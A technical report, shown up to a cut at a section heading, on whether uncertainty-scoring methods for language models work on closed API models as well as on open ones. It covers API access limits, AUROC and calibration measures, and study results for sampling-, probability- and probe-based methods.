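# Whether uncertainty estimation methods for language models transfer from open models to closed API models

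## What is an uncertainty score, and what does a closed API let a user see?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. It will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation methods give each answer a numerical score meant to show how likely it is to be right. Researchers developed many of these methods on small models with downloadable weights, where they could read the probabilities and look inside the network. Users reach most commercial models through an API instead. A program sends a question to the provider's servers and gets back text and little else.

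A model's overall accuracy is of limited help in judging a particular answer. If a model is right 85% of the time on medical questions, a physician still can't tell which answers fall in the other 15%. A score for each answer can help with that. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list what a system might do when the score is poor: decline to answer, check the claim against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model or a human expert, or let the model reason for longer.

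These uses require different things from a score. An office that can pay someone to read the most doubtful tenth of its answers only needs the score to rank them correctly from most to least doubtful. If an office promises its clients 95% accuracy on the answers it sends out unread, it needs scores that match how often those answers are correct.

### Confidence, uncertainty and access

The target model is the model whose answers a method scores. A confidence score should be higher when an answer is more likely to be correct, and an uncertainty score should be lower. Reversing one scale lets us compare the two.

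Wang and Zhang's notation also distinguishes uncertainty, U(x), which is assigned to a question x, from confidence, C(x, y), which is assigned to a question together with one particular answer y. If a model is asked many times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra six times in ten and Sydney the other four, the spread of its answers gives one value of U, whichever city the user receives. A good C would be high for Canberra and low for Sydney. Methods that compute U often take the answer itself from a separate run at low temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, and close to zero the model almost always picks the most likely token.

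Which uncertainty scores a user can compute depends on their access to the model. White-box access provides the weights and the internal states, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Grey-box access provides the output text and output probabilities, usually as log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token it produced. Black-box access provides only the output text.

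Published classifications often have only two levels, white-box and black-box, and they draw the line between them in different places. Semantic entropy, for example, is the entropy of a set of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as white-box, while Wang and Zhang classify it as black-box. Both classifications are defensible because the method has two versions. One weights each group by the model's token probabilities, and the other counts the answers in each group. Only the counting version runs on text alone, so two results tables that both list "semantic entropy" may contain results from different computations.

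Users of a closed API don't have the model's weights, so they can't use the Bayesian and ensemble methods in Ou and colleagues' survey, which all need white-box access. These methods vary the model's parameters or combine several trained copies. Most of the survey's black-box methods compare several answers to the same question. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, or use a second model as a judge. Each of these methods depends on API details that are easy to overlook.

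### What the main APIs return in late 2026

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pinocchio* that providers increasingly withhold even the log-probabilities of recent closed models. The providers' documentation supports this, though availability varies somewhat by model.

At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which governs how much text a model generates for its own use before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, log-probabilities and top_p (a cut-off that excludes improbable tokens) whenever reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so these parameters are never available on those two models. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, and the instruction implies that they return log-probabilities when reasoning is off, though OpenAI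 does not state this. Turning reasoning off also means measuring a different configuration from the usual one, since GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, reasons at medium effort by default.

Some OpenAI models lacked log-probabilities before GPT-6. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of the company's reasoning models had offered them since the first, o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, suggests that GPT-5.1 was a partial exception. Both threads rely on users' tests and recollections. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) provides firmer evidence for newer models. On 3 September, the company announced GPT-6 Astra without custom temperature, top_p or log-probabilities. It did not announce their return in its 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

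Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and rejects requests for more than one answer at a time. It caps temperature at 1 and, on Claude 4.7 and later models, rejects any lower value, so the temperature of those models is in effect fixed. This restriction is recent, as AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model's launch date as 16 April 2026. It still applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date to 9 November. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and the similar setting top_k.

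| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable | Fixed | No way to turn it off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unavailable while the model reasons | Fixed while the model reasons | User can turn it off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Request ignored | Fixed at 1 | No way to turn it off |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Request ignored | Fixed at 1 | User can turn it off, except at the two highest effort levels |
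| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request ignored | 0 to 1 | Off by default |

Access to log-probabilities can depend on the endpoint as well as the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint. A reply confirmed that the endpoint did not support them yet. Gemini 2.0 is long out of date, and the thread does not show what Gemini 4 returns.

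The limit of one answer per request is mostly an inconvenience, because a user can send the same question ten times and pay for ten requests. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has the same limit on its Kimi K2.5 model, while its other K2 models return up to five answers at once. The fixed temperature is a bigger problem. A temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, still provides the variation needed by methods that compare repeated answers. But users can no longer generate the answer to be scored in a separate low-temperature run. A researcher who wants to repeat a published experiment on Claude Opus 5.5 has to score either one of the random draws or the most common answer instead, and both choices change the experiment.

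A closed API can also silently ignore part of a request. A program that requests log-probabilities through Anthropic's compatibility layer gets a reply without them and no error. One participant in the GPT-5.2 thread suspected that OpenAI's servers similarly accept temperature and top_p values and then discard them. That is only a suspicion, but anyone comparing temperature 0.2 with temperature 1.0 on a closed model should check that the outputs differ.

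Users have also lost access to some reasoning text. In its older documentation, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, by late 2026 no setting returns the raw reasoning of any current model. Users can get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is now the default on the newer models. OpenAI added "concise reasoning summaries" with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and its settings for reasoning models include a field for generating a summary.

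This affects any method that looks for signs of doubt in the reasoning. Hayes and colleagues built a calibrator, a separate model trained on graded answers to predict whether an answer is correct, and they feed it whatever reasoning text the API exposes. With a current Claude model, that text is at best a paraphrase. Asking for the reasoning in the answer itself is not a reliable workaround, because Anthropic warns that several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, might refuse a request that tries to draw out their internal reasoning. An ordinary request to explain an answer is presumably safe, but the documentation does not say how to tell the two kinds of request apart.

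Since October 2026, OpenAI's Decisions API has returned typed answers from GPT-6 Luna to as many as 400 questions in one request. This could make repeated questioning faster, but OpenAI does not say in its announcements whether the API also returns probabilities.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

To test an uncertainty score, someone asks the model questions with known answers, grades each response as correct or wrong, and compares the grades with the scores. Four measures are common for this comparison.

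AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and actual accuracy. Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

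ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. The result depends on the choice of bins. Hayes and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence assigned to each answer and that answer's correctness, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't require sorting answers into bins. Lower scores are better, and both poor ordering and poor calibration raise the score.

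In this report, coverage is the share of answers that a system accepts at a given confidence threshold. In a field called conformal prediction, the word instead means how often a set of candidate answers contains a correct one. Ou and colleagues list several methods designed to achieve this second kind of coverage.

If three correct answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answers at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than both wrong answers, so those four pairs are correctly ordered. The correct answer at 0.4 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds one more correctly ordered pair. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

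If every score is squared, the correct answers score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, and the wrong ones 0.49 and 0.09. Squaring doesn't change how positive numbers rank, so the same five pairs are in order and AUROC is still 0.83. Almost all the other measures change. Average confidence, for example, falls from 0.62, which was close to the true accuracy of 0.60, to 0.44. The table gives the other measures, with two bins for ECE (below and above 0.5), and adds a third case in which every answer gets a confidence of 0.6.

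| Measure | Original scores | Squared scores | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.240 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 67% | 100% | 60% |

The scores in the last column are perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors, so ECE means little on its own. The coverage row matters more for transfer. A threshold of 0.5 accepts three answers under the original scores and two under the squared scores, although both rank the answers identically. To accept the same three answers, the user would have to lower the threshold to 0.25, and they couldn't tell that from the AUROC.

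The same thing happens with real data. Hayes and colleagues collected verbalized confidence, the confidence that a model states when asked, for 1,953 answers from seven models. Its AUROC was 0.610 and its ECE was 0.299. They applied Platt scaling, which passes every score through one S-shaped curve fitted to graded answers. ECE fell to 0.034 and the Brier score fell from 0.326 to 0.232. AUROC stayed at 0.610, so the rescaled scores matched average accuracy more closely but were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

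Researchers rely on AUROC partly because many methods produce scores that are not probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, can exceed 1, and Wang and Zhang's survey lists it among many sampling-based methods that do not directly give a confidence between 0 and 1. Computing ECE for such a method requires first converting its scores to probabilities, and fitting that conversion requires graded answers. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare methods with different scales. It has its own distortions, some of them serious when a test mixes easy and hard benchmarks.

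### Four meanings of "transfer"

A method can "transfer" from open models to closed ones in four senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, a method transfers to a closed model if it can run on that model. Users can mostly determine this from the API documentation. GPT-6 Astra's API does not expose hidden states, so a method that reads them cannot run on it, but a method that counts agreement among ten answers can.

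An uncertainty method may run on a model and still produce scores that don't discriminate, meaning that correct answers don't tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. This can happen even with full access to the model. Hayes and colleagues ran semantic entropy and several related methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the scores stayed near chance on hard reasoning questions.

Whether the ranking of methods transfers is a separate question from whether each method still works. Suppose method A has an AUROC of 0.80 on an open model and method B has 0.75. On a closed model, A might fall to 0.66 and B to 0.72, so that both still discriminate but the ranking is reversed. Or they might fall to 0.56 and 0.53, which preserves the ranking but leaves neither method worth much. The ranking matters to someone choosing a method from a published table, but someone who has already deployed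 a method cares only about its own AUROC.

In the most demanding sense, transfer means that a user can take a calibrator or a cut-off fitted on one model and apply it unchanged to another. The squared scores above show how this can fail even when AUROC is unchanged. Hayes and colleagues report a milder failure, in which the ordering of answers carried over to new models but the scores themselves needed recalibrating. On four open models absent from its training data, their calibrator had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.83, but its ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Platt scaling on 100 graded answers from each new model reduced the ECE to between 0.07 and 0.08.

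Much of the evidence on all four mixes up openness with size, because the typical comparison is between an open model of around 8 billion parameters and a closed flagship. Open models can also be large. DeepSeek-V3, which Ou and colleagues test, has downloadable weights and 671 billion parameters. Closed models can probably be small, since OpenAI sells GPT-6 Luna for a twentieth of the price of GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that Luna is much smaller, though price is only a rough guide to size. The same model can also be open or restricted depending on how it is used. Anyone with the hardware can download Kimi K2.5's weights and run them, but Moonshot AI's own API fixes the temperature and returns one answer per request.

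When a method does worse on a closed flagship model than on a small open one, lost access is only one possible cause. The larger model also makes fewer and different mistakes, and has usually had more training in reasoning. Testing the method on a large open model, once with its probabilities visible and once with only its text, would separate the effect of access from the effect of size. Ou and colleagues found that, among the open models they could fully inspect, every method tested gave larger models lower uncertainty estimates. A threshold set on a small model would therefore tend to accept more answers from a large one, even if the user had full access to both.

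## What is lost when a method can no longer read a model's probabilities or internal states?

In 2023, researchers could still expect commercial models to return output probabilities. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve uncertainty methods in a grey-box setting meant to suit users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The methods helped to catch wrong answers, but even with probabilities available, they were better at filtering out blatant mistakes than at finding the subtler errors of strong commercial models.

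GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models return no probabilities or hidden states, so four well-known uncertainty scores can't be computed for them as designed: the probability of the answer's tokens, the entropy of the token distributions, the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is right, and the output of probes trained on hidden states. An API user can find a substitute for each, and in some experiments the substitute did better than the original.

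### Sequence probability and token entropy

Suppose a model answers question x with the tokens y₁ to y_T. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Every further token makes that product smaller, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities:

ℓ(x, y) = (1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The exponential of ℓ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which makes a convenient confidence score between 0 and 1. Perplexity, the exponential of −ℓ, ranks answers in the reverse order, so it works as an uncertainty score.

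If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. A thirty-token answer in which every token has probability 0.95 has a product of only 0.21, which makes it look far worse. The geometric means are 0.88 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one, which reverses the order. But averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 29 tokens of a sentence have probability 0.99 and the token that names the year has 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.94.

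Token entropy takes the alternatives into account as well as the chosen token. At each position t it is

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log₂ p_t(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v that could come next, and the score for an answer is the average over its positions. If the chosen token has probability 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If forty rivals share that 0.4 equally, it is 3.1 bits. The full sum needs the whole vocabulary, but a short list is a workable approximation. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used only the 20 likeliest tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

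Average token entropy and average likelihood can both be useful, though not reliably. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested them on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, average entropy had an AUROC of about 0.85 for Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, its AUROC was only 0.71 and 0.70. The choice of formula also mattered. When Gemma-7B translated text, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with only 0.59 for average likelihood.

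### Counting answers instead of reading probabilities

When answers are short, an API user can estimate their probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose full output scores (logits) were not available. The paper sampled 50 answers to each multiple-choice question and used each option's frequency as an estimate of its probability. Some options never came up, so it smoothed the frequencies to avoid probabilities of zero.

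One study tested the effect of losing access to logits by estimating the uncertainty of Qwen-72B, an open model, with and without its logits. It measured uncertainty by the average size of the prediction set, the group of answer options that a conformal method keeps so that the right one is among them at least 90% of the time. Each question had six options, and a larger average set meant a less certain model.

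| Qwen-72B | From 50 samples | From logits |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction set size | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Sets containing the right option | 90.5% | 93.3% |

The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two estimated distributions was 0.05, where 0 means they are identical and the maximum is at most 1. Ye and colleagues concluded that sampling was a good approximation, which seems fair for average set size on questions with six fixed options. They did not compare how well the two methods separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling also took 50 requests per question, which is more than most users would pay for.

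With fewer samples, the estimate is too coarse to distinguish between high probabilities. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.95, the chance that ten samples all agree on it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At probability 0.999, the chance is 99%. Ten matching answers are the most likely outcome in both cases, so a user who sees them can't tell whether the model would give a different answer one time in twenty or one time in a thousand. A single log-probability would show the difference. With sampling alone, it takes 59 samples to bring the chance that they all agree on an answer with probability 0.95 below 5%.

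This coarseness lowers AUROC because it creates ties. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its ten samples agree completely on 800 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Those 850 answers all have the same score, so 40,000 of the 90,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, and each tie counts as half. Another 5,000 pairs are in the wrong order, because the wrong answer was unanimous and the right one was not. Even if every remaining pair is in the right order, AUROC is only about 0.72. Ou and colleagues observed that samples from small open models disagree less as the models grow. If the same is true of large models, the problem should be worse for them.

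Log-probabilities would break these ties, but they raise AUROC only if answers with probability 0.999 are right more often than those with 0.95. An overconfident model could give both right and wrong answers probabilities above 0.99, without tending to rank the right ones higher.

Sampling also has an advantage when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of answer a to question x is then a sum over every chain of reasoning r that the model might write:

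P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

The log-probability of the final answer gives only the last factor, P(a | x, r), for the one chain the model wrote. If the chain ends with "so the answer is C", the probability of C is likely to be close to 1 whether or not C is right. Each new sample has a new chain, so the frequency of C across samples estimates P(a | x).

Counting identical strings fails for answers of a sentence or more because the model rarely words them the same way twice, so a user has to judge whether differently worded answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, for example, compares one answer with several other samples and treats inconsistency as a sign of uncertainty. It can run on text alone, but it measures agreement between answers, not the probability of a particular sentence.

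### The probability of "True"

To compute another score, P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". This takes one extra request and does not require generating several answers.

Ou and colleagues tested P(True) on four small open models, and its performance varied widely. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.858 for Qwen3-4B, the highest of the sixteen methods they tried on that model. It was 0.650 for Qwen3-1.7B and close to chance for Llama-3.2-1B (0.523) and Llama-3.2-3B (0.487). They attribute the difference to how well each model can evaluate its own output, an ability that seems stronger in the Qwen3 family.

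P(True) was a poor estimate of how often answers were right, even where it ranked them well. On Qwen3-4B its ECE was 0.53, so anyone using it as a probability would have had to recalibrate it first.

On a closed API, the closest substitute is to ask the true-or-false question several times and count how often the model replies "True". This score also has limited resolution. If the model replies "True" all ten times for nearly all of its answers, most of the scores tie. The user could instead ask for a confidence as a number, which takes a single request but produces a different kind of score, since the model has to state its confidence in words. The two scores may not rank answers alike.

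### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small model that learns to predict from the target model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the hidden states to contain more information about correctness than the output probabilities do. If a classifier learns to predict correctness directly, with a suitable loss function and unlimited data, its output probability contains everything its inputs reveal about correctness. But language models mostly learn to predict the next token, so their output probabilities may leave out some of what the network has computed about whether an answer is correct.

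To test this, they collected answers from Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, graded them automatically against reference answers, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict the grades with three levels of access to the target model. The white-box version used the target model's hidden states. The grey-box version used only features based on the target model's probabilities and entropies. The black-box version used the hidden states and probabilities of a second open model, which was given the question and the answer. The second model was Gemma-7B for the two LLaMA models and LLaMA2-7B for Gemma-7B.

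The first three rows of the table below show each target model's average AUROC over TriviaQA, CoQA and a translation benchmark. The last row shows the three models' average AUROC on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Target model and task | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, written answers | 0.833 | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| LLaMA2-7B, written answers | 0.828 | 0.734 | 0.855 |
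| LLaMA3-8B, written answers | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| All three, multiple choice | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.754 |

On written answers, the overall averages are 0.819 with white-box access, 0.773 with grey-box and 0.815 with black-box. Losing the hidden states lowered the average by about 0.05, and using a second model recovered nearly all of it. Most of that recovery came from LLaMA2-7B's answers, for which Gemma-7B gave better uncertainty estimates than LLaMA2-7B's own hidden states did. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B may encode better information about the uncertainty of those answers than LLaMA2-7B does. For LLaMA3-8B, using a second model worked slightly worse than using LLaMA3-8B's own probabilities.

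This version is thus black-box only for the target model, because it still needs full access to another model. In this experiment the two models were about the same size, and all the targets were open models. Someone scoring the answers of a frontier API model would probably have to use a reader weaker than the target, and these results don't cover that case.

White-box probes also lose some of their advantage on questions unlike those they were trained on. For LLaMA3-8B on CoQA, a probe trained on CoQA had an AUROC of 0.769. A probe trained on TriviaQA got 0.725, barely above the 0.716 of the best probability-based score that needed no training. For LLaMA2-7B, the TriviaQA probe kept a much larger lead in the same test, 0.764 against 0.603. How much an API user loses therefore depends a good deal on whether they have graded answers to similar questions. They can collect those from any API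 and train a calibrator on the text, but they can't use them to train a probe on the model's hidden states.

### Does more access give a better score?

A method that reads only text can outperform one with access to probabilities. Ou and colleagues tested both kinds on the same small models. On Llama-3.2-1B, SelfCheckGPT, which reads only text, had an AUROC of 0.796 on TriviaQA, against 0.628 for perplexity, which uses probabilities. The table compares the two on all four models, first when the models answered directly and then when they wrote out their reasoning first.

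| TriviaQA, AUROC | Perplexity, direct | SelfCheckGPT, direct | Perplexity, with reasoning | SelfCheckGPT, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.628 | 0.796 | 0.641 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.606 | 0.833 | 0.602 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.710 | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.638 | 0.851 |

The Llama result shows that more access doesn't always help, but it doesn't show that less access is better. Perplexity beat SelfCheckGPT on both Qwen3 models when they answered directly. Even on Llama-3.2-1B, SelfCheckGPT's advantage was specific to TriviaQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, perplexity scored 0.613 and SelfCheckGPT 0.588, a gap well within the margin of error.

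Small size alone can't explain the pattern either, and model family seems to matter more, at least between 1 and 4 billion parameters. In the direct setting, SelfCheckGPT's lead grew from 0.17 to 0.23 between the smaller and the larger Llama, while perplexity's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.09 between the two Qwen3 models.

Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference. With it, SelfCheckGPT did best on all four, and the unnormalised sequence probability fell ten places in an overall ranking that combined seven measures. Ou and colleagues suspect that chains of reasoning vary so much in length and phrasing that they add noise to any score built from token probabilities. Since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 always reason before they answer, losing their log-probabilities may matter less than the older results on direct answers suggest. This is an extrapolation from very small models that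 reasoned only because they were prompted to.

Liu and colleagues' results with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suggest the opposite. The average likelihood of the answer's tokens outperformed semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that involved written answers, with a mean AUROC of 0.72 versus 0.65. But the models did not reason before answering, and Liu and colleagues appear to have used a version of semantic entropy that also draws on token probabilities, so this is not a clean comparison between using text alone and using probabilities.

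Mudgal makes the strongest case against token probabilities. He reports that in models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters, token entropy averaged below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark. He calls token entropy "blind" in small models. When he instead sampled five answers to each question, they often disagreed, and this disagreement was a usable sign of uncertainty in most of the models.

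This result calls for caution because the 35 combinations involve only four small models, some of which appear in more than one pair, and each combination has just 20 to 50 questions. The answers were also mostly a single letter or word. One of Mudgal's examples is also hard to believe. Asked a multiple-choice question, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which he explains by token probabilities above 0.999. Yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had that probability, all five samples would have been D, because his top_p cut-off of 0.95 would have removed every other option. The two measurements probably used different prompts or settings, or the entropy calculation contains an error.

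Entropy was more informative in other experiments. Ou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.694 from mean token entropy on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.825 on Qwen3-4B, both on TriviaQA with direct answers, but only 0.581 on Llama-3.2-1B, which Mudgal also tested. Entropy can be informative even for one-letter answers. On MMLU, entropy over the four options had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.79 for the models that Liu and colleagues used. If near-zero entropy is real, it is most likely a feature of very small models that give very short answers, and we can infer little from it about GPT-6 Astra's hidden probabilities.

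Small size could also explain why P(True) fails on the Llama models. P(True) improves from 0.650 on the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.858 on the larger one, which suggests an ability that emerges as models grow, although it does not improve in the Llama family up to 3 billion parameters. If the Qwen3 pattern continues, P(True) could be one of the more valuable scores that users of large closed models have lost.

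DeepSeek-V3 could have helped settle these questions, since it is both open and large. But Ou and colleagues ran their experiments on a single GPU and accessed DeepSeek-V3 through its API, where they tested only text-based methods. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.479 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than chance. Without perplexity or P(True) scores for the same answers, we cannot tell whether access to the probabilities would have improved the ranking or whether DeepSeek-V3's remaining errors are hard to detect by any of these methods.

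## Does comparing repeated answers still expose errors in large models?

Methods that compare repeated answers can run on any API, but they work only if a model's wrong answers vary more between attempts than its right ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, these methods score that answer as reliable. SelfCheckGPT's near-chance result on DeepSeek-V3 could mean that large models often repeat their errors, or it could be specific to that one test.

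### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to catch "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The user samples several answers to a question, often ten. An NLI model, a small model that judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, then compares them in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

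SE(x) = −Σ (n_k / N) log₂ (n_k / N)

In this counting version of the method, n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The three groups contribute 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332 bits, so the entropy is 1.16 bits. Ten different answers would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. If the model gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is 0 bits, whether that answer is Canberra or Sydney.

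Two-way entailment is a strict test of whether two answers agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

The method still did well on answers about a sentence long. Across 30 combinations of six open models and five sets of questions, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Longer texts needed extra steps, so for biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The counting version of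 the method beat two self-evaluation baselines on these biographies, but the test covered only 150 claims.

### Other ways to compare answers

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, while SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately. In the example above, SelfCheckGPT would rate Sydney much lower than Canberra because eight of the ten samples contradict it.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) replace all-or-nothing groups with a graph. Each answer is a point, and each pair has a similarity between 0 and 1. One of their measures is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. Another uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph to estimate the number of distinct meanings, and the estimate can be a fraction. A third, eccentricity, measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. If the similarities in the Canberra example are all 0 or 1, the average dissimilarity is 0.46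 and the estimated number of meanings is 3. Kernel language entropy (KLE) computes an entropy from a similar graph. All of these measures take their lowest value when the ten answers are identical, so they don't help detect repeated errors.

Other methods change the wording of the question between attempts. An answer then has to survive several phrasings as well as several samples.

### A test on hard questions

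The most direct challenge to these methods is in an appendix by Hayes and colleagues. They took 100 questions from each of seven difficult benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, science and obscure facts. They sampled ten answers to each of the 700 questions from Llama-3.1-8B and ran the official implementations of several methods. They also gave two larger open models a bigger set of questions.

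| AUROC on hard questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-4.1-30B | Devstral-2-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Self-consistency (share of samples that agree) | 0.477 | 0.559 | 0.514 |
| Best of three graph measures | 0.553 | 0.534 | 0.520 |
| SPUQ (alters the prompt between samples) | 0.482 | 0.588 | 0.553 |
| Conformal method without logits | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.497 |

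Llama-3.1-8B got about 150 of the 700 questions right. With that many right and wrong answers, a score unrelated to correctness would usually have an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.476 is indistinguishable from chance. Semantic entropy stayed near chance with more samples, scoring 0.486 with 20 and 0.477 with 40. The code seems to work, since the same pipeline scored 0.740 on TriviaQA, 0.679 on BoolQ and 0.629 on Natural Questions, which all have short answers. A trained calibrator scored 0.811 on the same Llama responses, so the right and wrong answers could be told apart.

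Semantic entropy also scored 0.479 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.489 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only closed model in the test. The Claude result matters most for API users, but it's the hardest to interpret because Claude was right only 25.3% of the time, barely more often than the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Either Claude faced harder questions, or something went wrong with its answers or their grading. Grading errors would pull any method's AUROC towards 0.5.

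Hayes and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from single benchmarks than the data support. Semantic entropy scored 0.352 on BBEH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 0.404 on LiveBench, which they take as a sign that the model commits to one long wrong answer in all its samples. But Llama-3.1-8B got only three of the 100 BBEH questions right, so that score depends on three answers. The SimpleQA score depends on two right answers, and the OmniMath score on six. LiveBench has 53 right answers, but its score is still less than two standard errors below chance. The evidence for the overall failure is stronger than the evidence for its pattern across benchmarks. The seven scores average 0.474, so pooling the benchmarks didn't cause the failure.

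Token probabilities would not have helped users detect Llama-3.1-8B's errors on these questions. The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.413, the lowest token's log-probability 0.447 and the sum 0.521. Wrong answers tended to contain likelier tokens than right ones, and the AUROC for the mean is far enough below 0.5 that chance is an unlikely explanation. The same table lists 0.520 for token entropy and 0.610 for verbalized confidence, but both figures also appear elsewhere in the paper for other tests, so they may not belong to this one.

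### Repeated errors or failed grouping?

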